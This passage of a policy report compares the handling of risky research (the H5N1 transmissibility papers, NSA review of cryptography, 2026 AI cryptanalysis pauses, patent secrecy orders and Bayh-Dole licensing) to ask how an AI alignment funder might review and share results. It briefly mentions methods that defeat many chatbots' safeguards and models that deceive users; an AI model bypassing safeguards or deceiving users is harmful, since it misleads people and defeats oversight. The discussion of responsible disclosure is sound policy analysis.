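It is unclear how much new evidence contributed to the board's reversal. The authors had clarified their results, and board members had seen unpublished data on the virus and heard a classified briefing. But the option the members preferred in December was also no longer available. Richards reports in *Flu Review Criticized* that Osterholm complained about the review process in a letter to NIH that April. Members on both sides of the vote still wanted a way to share sensitive results with selected people, and the board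 called the need for one "critical".

*Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favored full publication. Its editors decided not to consider redacting key details of any future paper or limiting access to it. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for giving restricted results to people who needed them.

### The Dutch export license

Fouchier still could not publish. The Dutch government decided that sending his manuscript to *Science*, a journal based in the United States, would count as exporting technology under a European Union regulation that lists highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

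The American debate had surprised the Dutch government. According to slides on the dispute hosted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), officials saw an export license as their only instrument. They had to use it before the manuscript was submitted, because *Science* would have had a constitutional right to publish it once it was in the journal's hands.

Fouchier argued that his work was basic scientific research, which the regulation exempts. But he might have faced up to six years in prison for going ahead without a license, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the license in April 2012. *Science* then published the paper.

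Erasmus Medical Center challenged the permit requirement in court on principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need permits, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court annulled that ruling in summer 2015, but only because Fouchier had already applied for and received his license, so the courts never settled whether his paper counted as basic research.

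Enemark argues that the Dutch government, like NSABB, faced a bad choice between censorship and full publication. He proposes a "permit for targeted export", which would let a government authorize researchers to send their findings to selected recipients. This would at least deal with the licensing problem the Americans ran into. Sharing findings this way would probably help the researchers' careers less than publishing in *Science*.

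### From reviewing papers to refusing grants

After this experience, US policy focused on the start of research. On March 28, 2012, a day before NSABB's second meeting, the government told its agencies to check the projects they funded for seven types of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins. An agency that found such a project had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risks, which could cover how they would publish. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or end the funding. In its first check, NIH reviewed 785 projects and flagged 10, seven of them on influenza.

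In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. A May 2024 policy combined the separate rules and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

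After more than a year of work, the United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on July 20. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaces all the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it infects. The 2011 experiments made H5N1 more transmissible, so they would probably be ineligible for federal funding today.

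Borderline proposals go to a single review body, which must confirm that they fall outside the ban and should normally answer within 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals might fall under the policy, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. If a project unexpectedly comes under the ban, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

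The policy is much weaker on publication and gives no official a veto over a finished paper. It suggests that journals consider extra review for risky manuscripts, and a project's safety plan can include warning a publisher before submission.

By late 2026 much of the policy was not yet in operation. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until the agency has its own rules. In mid-November, shortly before the 120-day deadline for agency guidance, Harvard Medical School still listed this research as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. About 40 projects remained on hold, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese article on the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

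Even some scientists who want tighter regulation find the policy's wording vague, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could turn out too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

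The funding ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will instead monitor the use of AI in biology. A scientist could therefore use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer but might not be allowed to make it.

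### How well the comparison with AI works

The imaginary team with the method for truthful progress reports is in much the same position as Fouchier and Kawaoka. In both cases, public money paid for a result that could protect people but whose details could also help someone do harm. Advocates of reviewing AI papers could cite the H5N1 case as evidence that a funder should prepare for such results before they arise. Critics could answer that a training method is too different from a virus for the case to offer much guidance.

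Many more people could act on a paper about a new training method than on the H5N1 papers. Making the virus takes a suitable laboratory and a lot of skill, and the Congressional Research Service thought that anyone trying it would need further technical knowledge even with the published methods. Trying out a training method would take only an open model and some rented computing power. But a small group with a better-trained open model is not nearly as dangerous as a small group with a pandemic virus. The method would add most to the power of the few companies and states that already train the strongest models.

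This changes what selective sharing could achieve. The government wanted the H5N1 details to reach health officials and flu researchers around the world without reaching terrorists, a separate group. The developers who need the imaginary method to make their models honest would also use it to make them more capable. A list of approved recipients would be short and fairly easy to write. It could keep the method from a hostile state, but it would do nothing about a race among the companies on the list.

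Secrecy would also delay rediscovery less in AI than in virology. Even in virology the delay might have been short, because two teams had independently reached similar results by different methods. NSABB noted that both had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely to try similar experiments. The imaginary method would be even easier to rediscover. A delay of a few months could still be useful if the main developers adopted the method during that time, but a program could not count on a delay of years.

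Redaction works best if defenders can manage without the withheld details, and the flu experts disagreed about whether they could. Some wanted to check bird samples for the specific genetic changes. Kawaoka thought it more important to look for the traits that such changes produce, which officials could do without a complete list of the changes. AI developers have no similar alternative. Knowing that a method exists isn't enough to make a model honest, so they need either the training details or enough time to work them out. Withholding those details therefore reduces safety more than it did in the flu case, at least until others rediscover the method.

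The H5N1 case is a better precedent for some alignment results than for capability spillover. For example, a team that finds a way to defeat the safeguards of many chatbots could announce the weakness and describe it privately to the developers, without publishing the prompts that exploit it. The main danger in such a case is misuse, and the attackers and defenders are mostly different people.

The route to publication also differs in AI. NIH learned of the problem because two scientists submitted papers to journals, and an editor at *Science* referred one of them to the agency. AI researchers often post their papers online before any journal or conference has reviewed them, so a public alignment program that relied on editors to flag dangerous results would usually learn of them at the same time as everyone else.

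### When to review

NSABB concluded that it had seen the work too late. It wanted researchers and funders to identify such problems early, not after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". By December 2011 people at a conference had heard the main result, and the government had to create a system for sharing the work while the authors waited. The funder could have foreseen much of this when it approved the grants.

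Early review also lets a funder withhold money, change the experiment or set conditions. Once the H5N1 papers had been written, HHS could only make a request. But a condition that requires security review before publication can bring the research under export controls, and some universities refuse grants with such a condition.

Early review can miss dangerous research because researchers can't always predict what they will find. In 2001 scientists working on pest control unexpectedly produced a form of mousepox virus that vaccination did not stop, which raised fears about smallpox. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the 2012 policy would have identified this research as a risk. NIH flagged only about 1% of the projects it checked, and officials who check hundreds of harmless projects may stop looking carefully.

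Early reviewers would probably find alignment research harder to assess than virology. They could easily spot the Stanford optimizer project, because its description mentions faster training. But they could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT or H3 from proposals for the early work on RLHF and induction heads.

There is also less reason to stop alignment research at the funding stage. A flu experiment can cause a disaster even if it is never published, because the virus might escape. Refusing the grant removes that danger, which publication review can't do. Most alignment experiments don't carry this risk, and the potential harm comes mainly from other people using the results. A funder that refused every project with possible spillover would also lose the safety benefits.

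For most alignment grants, an early check would help more with making arrangements than with deciding what to fund. The funder could ask which results would cause concern, who would need the details and whether sharing them abroad would require a license. The team could then report any such result when it appears, perhaps months before there is a paper. The 2026 pathogen policy imposes a similar duty to report surprises, although an alignment team would rarely need to stop work within the day.

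Government funders can review only the research they fund. When the Congressional Research Service wrote its report, the US government funded about 53% of the country's basic research and 39% of its applied research, so even a perfect review system would have missed a lot. The gap is probably wider in alignment, because much of the important work happens inside AI companies, as it did with RLHF and induction heads.

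## Cryptography research and the National Security Agency, 1977 to 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has twice tried to restrain unclassified research that it did not fund. In the late 1970s, university researchers were inventing new codes, and the agency eventually asked them to submit their papers for voluntary review. In fall 2026, it asked three AI companies to pause work that might break existing codes.

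The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and also protects those of the United States. Strong public codes make the first job harder, because foreign governments can use them too.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. They used no classified material. The NSA regarded the technique as classified anyway, according to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

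In July 1977 the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing cryptography research could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

Hellman and two students were due to present new work at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer thought this was legal but couldn't rule out a prosecution, and he advised against letting the students speak because a long court case would be harder on them. They stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action. Hellman had tried earlier to avoid conflict with the NSA, but its staff wouldn't tell him which subjects to stay away from.

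The government also used patent law, under which the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later he received an order that threatened him with two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the patent office gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

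Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it although the material was already in the open literature. He had approved the Nicolai order himself. His reviewers disagreed about whether the scrambler should be secret, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in such cases, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Executive Order 13526 now sets the opposite rule for classification, under which information is not classified if there is significant doubt about the need.

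### Inman's search for new controls

Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act. In October 1978 he gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he made his case in a public speech. He feared that foreign governments would improve their codes after reading American research, and that academics would independently discover the principles behind US codes and publish them.

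He did propose limits on any new controls. The controls would cover only a core of critical information, the government would have to justify each restriction in court, and people who lost money because of a restriction would be entitled to compensation. Congress wasn't interested, and the NSA's own history calls his bill "dead on arrival".

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. They thought the government might lawfully require review before publication if it set precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with their reading of the export rules.

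The NSA also tried to influence research through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of it. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment but refused to accept advice against a project unless the agency gave reasons. The NSA approved a proposal to the NSF from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. According to the agency's history, his wording was too general for reviewers to spot the threat.

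In August 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA, that it wouldn't fund parts of his latest proposal. The NSA wanted to pay for that work itself. Adleman refused, partly because he worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results. NSF gave him a grant in December on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and give NSF the option to review it before he published. If the government finished its review within 60 days and did not classify the result, he could publish it.

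MIT objected to this wording when Rivest's next grant came up. MIT thought the condition was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. NSF and MIT agreed on different wording in 1981.

Adleman's condition was much clearer than the terms of the UK's Alignment Project. It specified which results he had to report, whom to tell and how long a review could take, and left him free to publish everything else. But it relied on him to recognize a dangerous result, and it covered only information that the government might classify, which would exclude many results with capability spillover.

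### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The academics had no security clearances, so they had to assume that publishing cryptography research could harm national security. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider restrictions on that assumption, without committing to any.

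They rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 the group settled on a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals.
2. It would promptly return each manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could.
3. Authors who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser.
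4. Authors and journals could still publish whatever they liked.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and found national security problems in only two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction but does not say what the authors changed.

Davida was the only member of the group to reject the plan. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed more control. He also thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge that people could apply directly. He had told Congress that microprocessors could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine almost overnight. Many AI training methods can be put into practice just as quickly.

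The NSA's own complaint was that authors sent their papers to journals and to the agency at the same time, so a "blockbuster" paper might reach other people before the agency could object. Few papers caused problems, but the worry remained because a single major discovery could do more damage than all the other problem papers together.

Researchers used the system for about a decade. Inman later said that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The harm was also smaller than he had feared. Few buyers outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, and the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than it had projected. By 2014 he was worried about theft from American companies. He told Stanford Magazine that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

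Hellman also regretted letting ego influence how he reached his conclusions, though he thought they had mostly been right. When he saw the chance to make a great impact on society, he stopped asking whether publishing was right. A researcher with a breakthrough is a poor judge of its risks, which is a good reason to have someone else review the paper.

Wallerstein warned that other fields might find the system hard to copy. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject very well. AI research is far too large for one agency to read in this way, but a public alignment program could be small enough. The Alignment Project's first 60 grants might produce a similar number of papers, and AISI has technical staff who could read them.

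### What the AI companies published and withheld in 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies now test whether it can find weaknesses in cryptography. In fall 2026 these tests produced two kinds of results, which Anthropic handled very differently.

On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The papers described a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice systems and strengthened the case that others are secure. Anthropic said the work posed no real-world risk to current security (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

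Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) concluded that the attack required far too much computation to break current US standards. The cryptographers expected the attack to improve but didn't know whether it would ever matter in practice, and they advised users to continue moving to post-quantum systems. They also asked AI companies to share more of their work, including which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent. People trust a cryptographic system partly because it has survived attempts to break it, so failed attacks are useful evidence.

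Five days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the names of the affected systems. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

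The difference is probably due mainly to how soon someone could do harm. The published attack would need a powerful quantum computer and is impractical against current standards. The withheld findings concern systems already in use, so publishing them could help attackers before anyone replaces those systems.

Partial disclosure also caused problems. On December 2, before the companies identified the findings as theirs, the government issued two warnings that differed in tone. In one, three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other the NSA, writing alone, described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures, fell sharply, and its owners could not tell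 whether the weaknesses affected them.

### The pause and the proposed rules

The public learned of the findings months after the government did. According to VandeHei, the companies had been talking to the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and they believed they might succeed with enough computing power. The NSA was alarmed, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

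Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports. One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules for the longer term and had shared its proposals with the companies:

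- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- Commercial AI users would face limits on searching for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to act on the last point by promising, in their joint statement, stronger safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

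Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. On December 8, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) said the NSA had directed, not asked, the companies to limit their research. It added that the directive would cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research and that the agency's legal authority was unclear.

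Existing law offers no obvious basis for such broad rules. Executive Order 13526 doesn't generally let officials classify what a company discovers with its own money. Export controls, which the Commerce Department has traditionally used to restrict cryptography, could limit the work of foreign employees, but they are poorly suited to requiring American researchers to get clearances. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations looked for any law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA control over public cryptography research and found none.

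The 2026 pauses were also handled less openly than the controls of Inman's time, which he argued for in public and Congress examined. The public learned about the pauses from four news outlets within about a week (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*), and much of the reporting relied on anonymous sources.

### Who supports the restrictions and who opposes them

The main argument for restriction is that replacing encryption across the internet is slow, and an attacker who learns of a weakness first could exploit it before the work is done. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done sooner. Other organizations may need longer. The other concern is theft, since a rival state could steal an attack that a company finds.

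OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make decisions about code-breaking research because of its strong interest in national security. VandeHei also praises the cooperation between the government and the companies as smart and proactive.

Opponents argue that stopping the research would mainly hurt defenders. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign AI companies to do whatever American ones are not allowed to do. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and Chinese models are by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. The rules could also bar some foreign cryptographers from their own work if the government classified it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both industry leaders and independent experts think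 controls would harm national security.

In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) supports open research with responsible disclosure. He recalls the Clipper Chip, an encryption system proposed by the Clinton administration in 1993 that would have let the government read messages when authorized. An outside computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. Castro also cites a cryptographic standard that NIST withdrew after revelations that the NSA had influenced it. This second case is a reason for caution about telling the NSA about new weaknesses first, because the agency also breaks codes and might prefer to exploit a weakness for a while before telling the people who could fix it.

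Anthropic and OpenAI accept keeping their findings secret but defend the research itself. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies' distinction is a good one, because defenders can still move to safer systems if an attack is kept secret, but may not know they need to if the research stops. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which is some evidence for Goldwasser's view, although they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. A pause would be easier to justify if the companies couldn't protect the results from theft, but even then they would have reason to improve their security and resume the work.

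### Secrecy with an end date

Computer security researchers limit secrecy through a well-established practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for publication, often 90 days later. The maker has until then to send users a fix, called a patch. The fixed date gives the maker a reason to hurry and prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

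A weakness in the mathematics of a code is harder to deal with because everyone who uses the code has to replace it. But secrecy about the weakness can still end once people have switched, since most of the danger has then passed. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a deadline for their own switch but have not announced a date for publishing their methods. Some secrets might remain at risk even after everyone switches. Castro notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, which they could read later if they learned to break the old codes.

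A 90-day deadline would also suit a few alignment results, such as a way to bypass the safeguards of several chatbots. It would work less well for open models, because a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Capability spillover has no equivalent of a security patch, after which publication does less harm. If the imaginary team with the method for truthful progress reports kept it secret until every major developer had adopted it, the paper would still help a rival make its models better at long jobs, unless the rival had already found something similar.

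The harm from publishing would probably still shrink over time, as other researchers rediscovered the method or developed better ones, but nobody could say exactly when publishing would become safe. A program that withheld the paper would therefore have to choose a somewhat arbitrary release date. It could, for example, withhold the training details for six months and then publish them unless a reviewer gave new reasons to wait. Without a deadline, secrecy can continue long after anyone would choose to impose it. In 1980 the NSA had seven secrecy orders in force, and six covered inventions more than 40 years old.

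## Patents, secrecy orders and licenses for government-funded safety techniques

A patent might let an alignment program publish a safety technique while limiting its use for building more powerful models. Inventors must describe their invention publicly, but for about 20 years they can decide who may use it. However, a patent application also gives the US government an opportunity to impose secrecy, as it did with two encryption devices in 1978.

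Suppose researchers at an American university, working on a federal grant, find a training method that makes language models deceive their users much less often and also cuts the cost of training by 40%. The researchers want every developer to have more honest models but would rather not make training cheaper for all of them.

### Ownership under the Bayh-Dole Act

The university can keep the patent rights under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which Congress passed to help publicly funded inventions reach the market. It has to report the invention to the agency that paid for the research and mention the federal support in its patent application.

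In return, the government gets a free license to use the invention worldwide. A government safety institute could use the method to study honest models, and the Defense Department could use it to train a military model more cheaply. But the license covers only use by or for the government, so an agency couldn't pass the method on to AI companies for their commercial models.

The agency can restrict or remove the university's right to own inventions in "exceptional circumstances", if it determines that this would better serve the act's purposes. One of those purposes is to protect the public against "unreasonable use" of inventions, so the agency could plausibly cite capability spillover. However, it has to send its determination to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the award, usually long before anyone knows what the research will produce. Owning the patent also wouldn't let the agency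 stop the researchers from publishing.

### March-in rights

If the university keeps the patent but licenses it to only one company, or to nobody, the agency may be able to use its "march-in rights". It can require the university or its exclusive licensee to license someone else, and can grant the license itself if they refuse. According to GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, at least one of four conditions must hold:

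- The owner hasn't taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, or isn't expected to take them within a reasonable time.
- Action is necessary to meet a health or safety need that the owner or licensee isn't reasonably meeting.
- The owner or licensee isn't meeting federal requirements for public use of the invention.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its agreement to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained the agreement or a waiver.

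The health or safety condition might fit an alignment technique. If the university licensed its method to a single AI company and other companies' models continued to deceive people, the agency could argue that the public needed wider licensing. But the practical-use condition could count against a university that held the method back for fear of spillover, since it would be failing to put the method to use. March-in rights can only widen access to an invention, so an agency can't use them to cancel a license because the licensee is using the invention dangerously.

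No agency has exercised march-in rights. GAO counts about a dozen petitions since 1980, mostly about the prices of drugs and other medical technologies, and agencies rejected all of them. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. When the health department refused one of them in 2023, it said the drug was widely available and the procedure would take too long given the little time left on the patent. An AI training method could become obsolete in even less time. Some of the people GAO consulted still value the rights as leverage over patent owners.

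### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent policy disputes have been about money. In December 2023, under President Biden, NIST proposed that agencies could consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. About 91% of nearly 52,000 public comments supported the idea, but every university that commented opposed it. By December 2025, NIST had not finished the guidance or set a date to finish it. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Trump administration had not withdrawn it either.

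The Trump administration focused on universities instead, as Hogan Lovells' *Renewed focus on Bayh-Dole and federally funded inventions* explains. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard that his department was starting the process of licensing Harvard's patents to third parties. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, he also planned to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had failed to report or claim on time. The letter came during a wider conflict between the administration and Harvard, so it is weak evidence of how an agency would treat a dangerous invention. In February 2026 GAO reported that no agency had yet completed a march-in.

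Lutnick has also suggested that the government take a substantial share of the royalties on patents from research it funds. In *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin*, the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the act, puts the proposed share at half. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (October 2026), Allen attacked a related suggestion that the government manage its research like a venture fund. Either change could distort an alignment program, because the government would profit from capability spillover while deciding whether to restrict it.

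An alignment funder could make a smaller change, perhaps more useful for alignment, by adding a question to invention reports about whether the invention makes models more capable or cheaper to train. Agencies are moving to a single system for reporting federally funded inventions, and in March 2026 NIST published a sample form after GAO recommended clearer guidance. Grantees already have to report inventions, so the funder might learn about spillover before the paper came out, but the report alone wouldn't give it a right to delay publication.

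### Secrecy orders

If the university applies for a patent, the patent office checks the application under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Security staff compare it with a list of sensitive technologies and, if it may involve one of them, send it to a defense agency, such as the Defense Department or the Department of Energy. If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order.

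Applicants can't know in advance whether their invention is on the list, because the current version is secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. The government blacked out nearly everything except the broad headings when it released the 2009 version.

The legal standard for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a "property interest" in the invention. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an agency with such an interest needs to believe only that disclosure *might* harm national security, while an agency without one must conclude that it *would*. The chapter doesn't define a property interest, so it's unclear which standard applies to the university's method. The government's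 free license under the Bayh-Dole Act might count as one, in which case a federal grant would make an invention easier to suppress.

A secrecy order would cover much more than the patent application. *Secrecy Orders*, part of the USPTO's manual, explains that an order restricts disclosure of the invention "in any form", so the team couldn't present the method at a conference or describe it to a new colleague without permission. If the researchers had already told an American colleague in the United States, they would have to warn that person about the order and the penalties. If they had told a visiting student from abroad, they would have to report the student to the USPTO and keep the order secret from him. Few AI laboratories could comply without disrupting their work.

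The mildest type of secrecy order mainly controls exports and lets applicants seek patents in certain friendly countries. Another type requires the application to be handled like other classified material. The strictest forbids disclosure to anyone without written permission, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this rule.

Secrecy orders last a year, but the patent office must renew them whenever the sponsoring agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. In peacetime, orders can be renewed any number of times. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly breaks an order can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the applicant can lose the patent rights and any claim to compensation.

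An applicant can ask the patent office to lift a secrecy order, then appeal to the secretary of commerce. But the patent office forwards these requests to the appropriate defense agency, which decides them. The USPTO expects only five requests a year to lift an order, and 20 to change one or permit some disclosure (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025).

Applicants can claim compensation once the patent office finds that their invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If they and the agency can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and they can sue for the rest. A congressional report in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real". The right would be especially weak for the university team, because a training method might not qualify for a patent, and the government could then keep it secret without owing the team anything.

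The table shows how often the government has used secrecy orders. The figures through 2024 come from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article with figures added later, and *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion. Both give the same total.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
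|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

New secrecy orders are rare. The patent office's director told Congress that the office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025 (Squires, 2026). That is roughly one new order for every 4,700 applications. But the government seldom lifts an order once it has imposed one. In 2024 the Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders. The NSA sponsored two, after sponsoring none in the previous four years. The counts don't show whether any order concerned AI.

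### Publishing before applying

The university team can avoid all this by publishing its method and never applying for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act gives the government power over patent applications, not papers. In a 1979 remark quoted by Nestor, Inman, then the NSA's director, acknowledged that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if the inventor had gone to a journal instead of the patent office.

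The team might not have to give up its patent, because US inventors have a year after publishing to apply for one. Nestor argues that this gap has grown since 2013, when a new patent law extended the grace period to more kinds of disclosure abroad. The law also gave inventors a reason to publish quickly, because publication can protect them if someone else independently discloses the same invention before they apply. The team could post its paper in January and apply in December, when a secrecy order would achieve very little.

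If the team publishes early, it might lose its patent rights in China and some European countries, where grace periods are much stricter. This matters if the university wants to control how foreign developers use the method, but many AI researchers have no such plans.

As one remedy, Nestor considers ending the grace period for inventions that might come under a secrecy order. She thinks this would be fair only if the government published more of its list, so that inventors knew when to be careful. Ending the grace period would do little for alignment research, because researchers who don't want a patent could still publish. It would mainly affect those who hoped to use a patent to restrict their method, who are probably the most concerned about its dangers.

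Nestor also doubts that secrecy orders on private inventors are always constitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. An order that stops people from describing their own invention is harder to justify, since the information never belonged to the government. She thinks a particular inventor could win even though the act as a whole might survive, but inventors struggle to get a court to consider the argument.

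### Patent secrecy in Britain

British law grants similar powers and has the same gap. Section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office forbid disclosure when an application contains the kind of information a minister has identified as a possible danger to national security. It also covers information that might endanger public safety, which could include an AI method with no military purpose.

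In practice the public safety power is "rarely, if ever, used", according to *Secure Patents* (Leaning, 2022), a presentation by a senior examiner at the patent office. Four examiners check more than 30,000 applications a year, and about 100 become subject to section 22. The examiners look for defense technology, not everything with a possible military use, so a method for training honest models would probably pass their check. The government publishes an edited version of its list of sensitive technologies, which gives British applicants more warning than American ones get.

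An applicant who did receive a secrecy direction would have fewer rights than in the United States. British law provides no appeal, although the applicant can ask the Ministry of Defence to review the decision. The government may pay compensation for hardship but doesn't have to, and Leaning describes such payments as very rare. Ministers have to reconsider each case at least once a year, yet the oldest directions have lasted more than 80 years. Violating a direction is punishable by up to two years in prison, as in the United States.

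Publishing first would protect a British team from section 22 too, but it would usually prevent the team from getting a British patent, because Britain has no general grace period like the American one.

### The Alignment Project's license

Grantees of the UK's Alignment Project own the intellectual property they create, much as American universities do under the Bayh-Dole Act. AISI told applicants that, in return, the project receives a free, nonexclusive, worldwide license to use it. AISI called the license "irrecoverable", presumably a misprint for "irrevocable", which would mean that the grantee can't cancel it.

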